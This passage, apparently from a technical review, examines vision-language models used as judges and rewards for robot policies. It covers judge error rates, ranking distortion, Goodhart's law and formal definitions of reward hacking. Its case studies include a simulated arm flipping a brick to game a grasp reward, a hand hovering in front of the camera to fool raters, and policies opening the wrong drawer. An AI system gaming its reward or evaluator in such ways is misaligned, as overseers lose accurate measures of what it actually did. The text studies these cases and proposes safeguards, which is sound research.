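|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.619 | 0.675 |
| ViFailback-8B | 0.587 | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC-7B | 0.514 | 0.555 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | 0.503 | 0.506 |

Every specialist did worse than its base model, though the difference was negligible for Guardian and FailSense. Guardian comfortably beat its base model on the two sources its developers released, but on the other eleven it scored 0.596 to the base model's 0.639. Fine-tuning seems to have helped it on familiar recordings but hurt it on unfamiliar ones.

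RoboJev shows a milder version of this pattern. Chen reports a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on 268 new recordings of a robot model that also appears in the training data. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot programming and testing, also gives RoboJev's results on 459 recordings from other laboratories and robots. On those recordings, RoboJev would rank a random success above a random failure 89.0% of the time, compared with 90.0% for its base model.

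A vision-language model can score high accuracy on a test set made up mostly of failures even if it rarely recognizes success. RoboFAC-7B's reported accuracy is 80.6%, but 79.7% of the test recordings were failures, so a judge that rejected every recording would have scored almost the same. On the FailBench sample from the same source, RoboFAC-7B rejected all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes.

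Navasardyan and colleagues improved the best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, without retraining it. They gave it four frames and the instruction, and it drew a box around the area that would decide the outcome. Software cropped the images from fixed cameras to that box to remove distractions, and Gemini judged the cropped recording. This raised its average balanced accuracy by 2.3 points, to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. The score on assembly tasks was still only 0.591, and cropping can't reveal a contact that the camera didn't capture.

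### A lucky movement in RobotArena ∞

A high score can be misleading even when the judge has seen the outcome correctly. Jangir and colleagues describe a policy, Octo, that slowly lowered its arm onto the workbench in one group of simulated environments. It succeeded by coincidence because the target object was in the way, and it scored higher than policies that made longer but unsuccessful attempts. The paper is inconsistent about the ranking, because its main text lists a different policy, RoboVLM, as the top scorer in these environments.

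The judge had the simulator's contact data, so a better camera angle would probably not have changed the score. A person using the same progress scale might also have given Octo the points. The error is treating one lucky contact as evidence of skill. The evaluator can avoid it by testing each policy with the object in several positions.

### How judge errors distort a comparison

Suppose a judge detects a share *d* of a policy's successes and falsely accepts a share *a* of its failures. If the policy's true success rate is *p*, then

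*observed success rate = p × d + (1 − p) × a*

The table applies this to two policies. The judge detects 90% of successes for both.

| | Weaker policy | Stronger policy |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 20% | 30% |
| Observed, with 10% false acceptance for both | 26% | 34% |
| Observed, with 25% false acceptance for the weaker policy only | 38% | 34% |

When the error rates are equal, the policies stay in the right order but the gap shrinks from ten points to eight. In general, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by *d* − *a*, which equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. At a balanced accuracy of 0.77, the best score on FailBench, a ten-point gap would appear as 5.4 points. For policies that succeed about half the time, detecting it would take about 3.4 times as many rollouts as with perfect scoring. At 0.60, the gap would appear as two points and detecting it would take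 25 times as many.

A mediocre judge can still rank policies well if it scores enough rollouts. On FailBench's recordings from RoboArena, GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 0.73, so it was wrong about a quarter of the time. Yet its scores for RoboWorld's generated videos correlated almost perfectly with the RoboArena leaderboard. The two tests used different videos and scoring scales, but their results are compatible, because errors that shrink every gap between policies' scores by the same factor don't affect the correlation.

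The observed success rate can still be too high or too low. The survey by Li and colleagues finds that judges tend to accept failures, and cites one judge that accepted 61 of 101 failed runs. *OSCAR* concludes that its judge under-reports success, since it accepted only 10% of failures but rejected 34% of successes on 100 recordings of real robots. By the formula, the judge under-reports success only for policies that succeed more than about 23% of the time. A policy with a true success rate of 10% would appear to succeed in nearly 16% of rollouts.

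Unequal error rates are more serious because they can reverse a ranking. In the table, the weaker policy scores higher if the judge accepts more than 20% of its failures. Running more rollouts only makes the wrong order look more certain.

### Do error rates really differ between policies?

In the tray experiment, Guan and colleagues compared an untrained controller with one trained on successes that the simulator had confirmed. Training raised the success rate from 66.8% to 97.0%. The same judge, with the same prompt and camera, accepted as successes 31.1% of the untrained controller's hovering failures and 50.0% of the trained controller's. A larger share of the trained controller's failures were below the rim, where the judge missed nearly all failures.

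The ranking held in this case because the better controller rarely failed. Accepted hovering failures fell from 5.0% of all rollouts to 0.9%. But if two policies each failed half the time, always by hovering, the same difference in false acceptance rates would shift the comparison by more than nine percentage points.

Guru and colleagues also found that a judge's accuracy can vary widely between policies. They had judges sort 200 rollouts per policy into five categories, one for success and four for kinds of failure. Gemini 3.1 classified 63.1% of rollouts correctly for the policy DreamZero, but only 46.6% for π0.5 and 43.8% for MolmoAct2. Confusing two kinds of failure also counts as an error, so these figures don't measure false acceptance. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 was about equally accurate for all three policies, at 50.5% to 53.2%, but it classified more than half of DreamZero's successes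 as failed grasps.

### The case for using a judge

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 methods for checking robot behaviour. It concludes that human verdicts come closest to the intended task but cost the most, and that cheaper, more frequent verdicts tend to be less credible. Less credible verdicts can still be useful, because a vision-language model can score every rollout from a robot that runs all night and rescore old recordings when the evaluator changes the success criterion.

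A vision-language model can also apply the same written standard to every policy, without information about which laboratory made it. With fixed settings, its verdicts won't drift over a long day. Human scorers sometimes disagree, although Toyota's rarely did about whether a rollout had succeeded. However, a shared standard doesn't guarantee equal error rates across policies, as the tray experiment showed.

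Consistency also depends on keeping the prompt fixed. Li and colleagues describe a test in which researchers reworded the instructions for 613 real-robot recordings. For 15.3% of the recordings, GPT-5.1 rated the attempt a failure under one wording and a success under another. Rewriting the prompt partway through a comparison could therefore change the result even if the robots performed the same.

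Software that checks a simulator's internal state can also be wrong. Li and colleagues cite an audit that found 22 bugs in seven simulation benchmarks, including a check that counted a bottle knocked off the table as placed in a bin. After the auditors' corrections, one method's success rate on part of LIBERO-Pro rose from 0.4% to 53.2%, which moved it from last place to first. Some of the bugs were in the instructions and starting positions, so the success checks weren't the only cause.

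In *RobotArena ∞*, the judge ranked six policies in the same order as people did in 8,749 pairwise comparisons. Two random orders of six policies have a 1 in 720 chance of matching. This is good evidence that a judge can distinguish between policies, though this judge had simulator data that would be unavailable in a physical trial.

### Checking the judge on each policy

The most useful check is for a person to label a random sample of each policy's rollouts without seeing the judge's verdicts. The evaluator can then estimate *d* and *a* for each policy and reverse the earlier formula:

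*true success rate = (observed success rate − a) / (d − a)*

For the weaker policy in the table, this gives (0.38 − 0.25) / (0.90 − 0.25) = 0.20, which is correct. The paired correction described for simulators also works here, with human labels in place of physical results.

The sample must be fairly large. Fifty labelled rollouts per policy would include about 40 failures by the weaker policy and 35 by the stronger one. The difference between false-acceptance rates of 25% and 10% would then have a standard error of about 8.5 points, so the evaluator could easily miss the difference.

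Labelling more of the rollouts that the judge passed makes the problem easier to find. In 25 passed rollouts from each policy, a person would expect to find about 13 false acceptances for the weaker policy and five for the stronger one. The evaluator also needs labels for some rejected rollouts to estimate how many successes the judge missed. The two samples together give the true success rate:

*true success rate = share passed × share of passes that are correct + share rejected × share of rejections that are wrong*

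Evaluators should report both error rates for each policy. Pooling the two policies in this example would give a false-acceptance rate of about 18% and hide the reason for the wrong ranking. Error rates from another laboratory are a poor substitute because FailBench scores vary so much between sources. The tray experiment also suggests collecting new labels after further training, because the policy may start to fail in ways that the judge is worse at detecting.

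Extra camera views help with failures that one camera can't show. In an earlier part of the tray study, judges often missed hovering cubes when given an angled view and cubes lying behind the target when given the low front view. But a judge may not combine the views correctly. In one FailBench recording, the grapes seemed to be in the gripper from one camera, but two others showed them still on the table. Gemma-4-31B received all three views and still labeled the attempt a success.

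An evaluator could ask the model about each camera view separately and accept the rollout only if every answer is yes. This should reduce false acceptances, but it would also reject some real successes, particularly if one camera's view is blocked.

Other sensors can supply evidence that no camera captures. A gripper holding a 4 cm cube has its fingers 4 cm apart, so a reading of the finger positions could reveal that a cube behind the rim is still in the gripper. Four of FailBench's sources include force or sound recordings, but none of the tested judges used them. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026), a study of robot planning, found that describing the scene in text, with contact information from the simulator, improved a vision-language model's decisions. The same information might help a judge tell whether the robot has let go of the cube.

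## When robots are trained on the proxy

A judge used only for evaluation does not change the policy. In reinforcement learning, the judge's score becomes the reward, and training makes the high-scoring variations of the policy's behaviour more frequent. If a judge wrongly passes a kind of failure that occurs once in a hundred rollouts, the measured success rate is one percentage point too high. In training, the same failure receives full reward, so it can become common.

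### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimizing a proxy can break its relationship with the goal. These four often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart happens whenever the proxy is noisy. If *M = G + noise*, where *M* is the measure and *G* the goal, the highest values of *M* tend to combine a good *G* with lucky noise. Suppose a developer measures each checkpoint's success rate with a standard error of 16 percentage points, and the true rates have a standard deviation of 10 points. A checkpoint that measures 30 points above average is then, on average, only about 30 × 10²/(10² + 16²) ≈ 8 points above it. That checkpoint is still a better choice than a random one. However, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that this result depends on the noise. If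 the proxy is occasionally wrong by a huge amount, the highest scores can go with lower true values. This could happen with a simulated robot rewarded for distance travelled, if a bug in the simulator sometimes flings it across the room.

In extremal Goodhart, optimization moves the policy outside the range in which the proxy worked. Among ordinary policies for carrying a cup, those with less jerk may succeed more often, but a robot that never moves has the lowest possible jerk and fails the task.

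Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal. In Cowling's experiments, policies trained on more demonstrations had lower action error and more successes. A developer could also lower the average error by adding recordings of an arm waiting at rest, which are easy to predict, but this wouldn't help the robot pick up a ball.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with a different goal. For example, a robot maker that knows a buyer will judge videos from a front camera could tune the robot to look good from the front. Manheim and Garrabrant include cases where the evaluator's own incentive creates the problem. They call these cobra effects, after a story about people who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. A reward is this kind of incentive. The policy need not intend to deceive, because training reinforces any behaviour that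 scores well.

### A formal definition of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let *J*(π) be the total reward that policy π earns on average. A proxy reward and the true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that they put in opposite orders:

*J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)*

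In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, the proxy and true reward are a hackable pair, because cleaning just the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms can score higher than another on the proxy and lower on the true reward.

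The second proxy also becomes hackable if the robot can choose at random which rooms to clean. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, scores 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. One that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40% of the time scores 0.4 on the proxy and 1.4 on the true reward, so the first robot has the higher proxy score but the lower true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that, constant rewards aside, a proxy is unhackable over all policies that can randomize only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does.

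Almost no practical proxy meets that standard, so the definition mainly shows that training could make a policy worse, not that it will. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is conservative and cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues in which training on deliberately imperfect rewards led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical definition based on an existing policy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on that policy's behaviour, and it is hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the existing policy. This is closer to what a developer needs to know, which is whether training will make the robot worse.

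### An upside-down brick

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. An untrained policy almost never does this by chance, and the arm didn't learn the task when only a finished stack earned a reward. The team therefore added rewards for intermediate steps, similar to the milestones used to give partial credit.

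| Step | What the software checked | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The point between the fingertips is near the first brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp | The first brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | The bricks are stacked | 1 |

Popov and colleagues assumed that the brick could be 3 cm above the table only if the arm was holding it. During development, however, the software measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm learned to earn the grasping reward by flipping the brick over. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) identifies that point as the underside. The post implies that the reward increased with height, but Krakovna later clarified in a reply to a reader that the reward was a fixed amount once the underside was above 3 cm.

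The measure recorded only the height of one face of the brick, not whether the gripper held the brick, which way up it was, or where it was relative to the other brick. While the arm only pushed and lifted bricks, a raised underside did indicate a grasp. It no longer did so in a position the team hadn't considered, which makes this a case of extremal Goodhart.

Two other versions of the reward failed in other ways. One produced grasps unsuitable for stacking. With the other, the arm didn't stack the brick because the grasping reward would have stopped before the stacking reward began.

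Krakovna and colleagues suggest a fuller specification, in which the brick must also be the right way up and lined up with the top of the other brick. Popov and colleagues trained the arm to do the whole task using the stacking reward alone, without the intermediate rewards. They started each training attempt at a random point in a successful run by an already trained controller, so the arm was often close to finishing. This method removes the proxy, but it requires a person or a controller that can already do the task.

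### A hand in front of the camera

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an attempt to train robots without writing a reward by hand. A person watches two short clips of a robot and picks the one closer to the goal. Software then finds the reward function that best explains the person's choices, and reinforcement learning trains the policy on it. The person compares new clips as the policy improves. About 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

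A simulated hand trained to grasp an object learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The measure recorded which clip looked better to a person watching from that camera. It didn't include the hand's distance from the object or whether the two were touching. Manheim and Garrabrant would call this metric manipulation, a type of causal Goodhart, because the hand changed the image without changing the outcome.

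The scorers here were people, so replacing an automated judge with a human one may not help if both see the same images. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. The post reports that this solved the problem but gives no figures.

### Fewer failures, but harder ones to detect

A judge can become less reliable even when nobody trains the policy on its verdicts. In the tray experiment by Guan and colleagues, the policy left fewer cubes hovering after training, but a larger share of those cubes were below the tray's rim, where the judge usually missed them.

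The controller in that experiment followed a script with adjustable settings, such as how far to lower the cube and whether to let go. In each round, software ran the script 100 times with randomly drawn settings. It kept the settings from attempts that the simulator confirmed as successes, and drew the next round's settings from a distribution fitted to them. Training did not use the judge's verdicts. The table covers five rounds with each of 20 random seeds, or 10,000 rollouts per column.

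| | Untrained | Fitted to all attempts | Fitted to successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 66.8% | 66.7% | 97.0% |
| Hovering cubes | 1,592 | 1,764 | 175 |
| Hovering cubes that the judge accepted | 497 | 721 | 86 |
| Share accepted, averaged over seeds | 31.1% | 41.4% | 50.0% |
| Share of hovering cubes below the rim | 31.3% | 45.7% | 52.6% |

The middle column shows a control that was trained on every attempt, including failures. This training didn't raise the success rate, but it accounts for about half of the increase in the share accepted. The rest came from selecting successes.

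The larger share of low hovers probably has a cause specific to this controller, which drew the height from the same distribution whether or not it released the cube. Learning to release cubes lower down therefore also lowered the ones it failed to release. Guan and colleagues point out that a neural network policy might not link the two heights in this way.

An evaluator needs both counts, as a smaller, invented example shows. Suppose a judge accepts 10 of 40 hovering cubes before training and 6 of 8 afterwards. Undetected failures fall from ten to six, while the judge's miss rate rises from 25% to 75%. The judge rejects only two hovers after training, so an evaluator who still assumed a 25% miss rate would estimate about three hovers in total, when there were eight.

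In other experiments, Guan and colleagues let a judge choose the training data. As a control, they shuffled the judge's verdicts separately within the successes and within the failures, which kept the number of mistakes the same but assigned them to random rollouts. The largest difference was for the judge Qwen3-VL-8B with a low front camera. The policy trained on its verdicts left the cube behind the tray in 15.4% of final rollouts and succeeded in 75.8%. With shuffled verdicts, the figures were 1.2% and 92.8%. A judge that consistently misses one kind of failure can teach the policy to repeat it, whereas random mistakes don't favour any particular failure. But only four of the eight combinations of judge, task and camera showed a clear increase in the failures that the judge tended to miss.

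### Opening the wrong drawer

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained policies directly on visual reward models, which score a robot's video against an instruction. In one task, a simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer was already partly open. A rollout counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot opened the upper drawer more than 20 mm further and didn't complete the task. The simulator's record of the drawers, which the reward models never saw, determined the true outcome.

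The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of rollouts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table shows how these rates changed, in percentage points, after training on two reward models and on the simulator's measure of task completion.

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong drawer | Average Robometer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | +0.137 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 | +0.057 |
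| Task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 | +0.062 |

If opening the wrong drawer does as much harm as opening the right one does good, training on Robometer had no net benefit, though a developer who tracked only the success rate would think it had worked.

The first and last rows also illustrate Skalse and colleagues' definition. The policy trained on Robometer gets a higher Robometer score than the one trained on task completion, but succeeds less often, by 3.7 points (the 95% interval just reaches zero). Under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, this policy would not be reward hacking if success were all that mattered, because it still succeeds more often than the starting policy.

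The problem also appeared on a real robot arm, tested with 120 trials per group. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the policies trained on Robometer and 10.0% for those trained on task completion.

Robometer would have passed an ordinary accuracy check. It scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, because in most failures the robot made little progress. When the robot failed by choosing the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time.

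Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that keeps the new policy close to the old one:

*new share of an outcome ∝ old share × average of e^(reward/β)*

A smaller *β* allows a larger change. The table applies the formula with *β* = 0.5, using the average score for each kind of rollout in place of individual scores.

| Outcome | Share before | Average score | Predicted share after | Measured share after |
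|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.64 | 30% | 27% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.61 | 23% | 25% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 47% | 48% |

*β* was chosen to match the fall in other failures, so only the split between the first two rows tests the formula. Successes and wrong drawers both become more frequent because both score far above the overall average of 0.32. Robometer scores successes slightly higher than wrong drawers, but not by enough to prevent the increase in wrong drawers.

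In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a block and ignore a decoy. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so it sometimes stacked the decoy instead of the correct cube. The effect of training then depends on which of the two stacks scores higher. Luo and colleagues tested three arrangements and predicted a problem in one, where decoy stacks scored 0.67 and correct ones 0.55. Training on Robometer raised the rate of decoy stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two.

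Other failures are easier to notice. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a policy trained on a vision-language model's scores for a nut-assembly task. The scores rose during training, but the policy never completed the task, and any independent measure of success would have shown that.

### Evidence for four safeguards

The best-supported way to detect these problems is to measure the outcome with something that training never uses. Guan and colleagues and Luo and colleagues both used the simulator's record of object positions. The drawer results show that the measure must also distinguish kinds of failure, since measuring success alone revealed no problem. Developers need to repeat the measurement during training because true performance can rise at first and then suddenly collapse while the proxy keeps improving, as Skalse and colleagues describe. But the independent measure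 also becomes a target if developers repeatedly use it to choose which version to keep.

Independent measurement is harder on a physical robot. *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* describes a plan to plot independently checked outcomes next to the judge's scores during training. The plan is sensible but untested. The paper's only robot results are for the existing policy, which put a cube in a container in 28 of 50 trials before any training on the judge's scores.

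A second safeguard is to have people audit a sample of apparent successes. None of these studies tested such audits during training, but their figures allow rough estimates of how many videos a person would need to watch. If Robometer passed right and wrong drawers equally often, nearly half of the trained policy's apparent successes would involve the wrong drawer, and a person who watched five would have a 96% chance of seeing at least one such failure. In the tray experiment, hovering cubes make up less than 1% of apparent successes after training, assuming that the judge passes every real success and no other failures. A person would need to watch about 340 videos to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Auditors also need a view that shows the failure, which OpenAI's human scorers lacked.

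Some experimental evidence supports adding camera views. Guan and colleagues had the judge check a second view before accepting a rollout for training. In the tray setting where Qwen3-VL-8B had done worst, this raised final success from 75.6% to 94.0%. Across all eight settings, success was between 93.8% and 97.4%, close to the 97.0% achieved with perfect labels. Making the judge stricter without adding a view was less reliable. In one stacking setting, it lowered success from 91.4% to 72.8% because the judge rejected too many real successes. None of these studies tested touch or force sensors as a safeguard.

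Luo and colleagues changed the images instead of adding a view. After each simulated rollout, they returned every object the instruction didn't mention to its original place, rendered the images again and scored them with Robometer. A robot that had opened the wrong drawer now appeared to have done nothing. Training on this reward raised the success rate by 14.1 points and the rate of opening the wrong drawer by only 1.9. On the real robot, the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials. This method needs a simulator during training, and it wouldn't stop a hand from blocking the camera.

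The last safeguard is to retest the judge on the current policy's failures. The tray study shows why one test is not enough. In the original test, the judge accepted none of the failures seen from the low front camera, but every hovering cube in that test was above the rim. In later training rounds, when the judge chose the training data, hovering cubes made up 81% of the failures it accepted.

Luo and colleagues propose a version of this test to run before training. The developer labels rollouts of the starting policy and compares the average scores of different outcomes. The reward is unsafe if wrong-object failures score higher than the rollouts they would replace. The check was correct in all nine of their training studies, and in seven they made the prediction in advance. The check requires 120 to 512 labelled rollouts, while a single training run uses 5,040 rollouts. These results are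 encouraging, but they cover only two tasks and one type of failure.

Checking the starting policy also can't reveal a trick that appears only later in training, as flipping the brick may have. Collecting new labels as the policy changes addresses this. Vitalab's *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2024), a summary of the paper behind OpenAI's post, reports that policies performed poorly when people supplied all their comparisons at the start of training.
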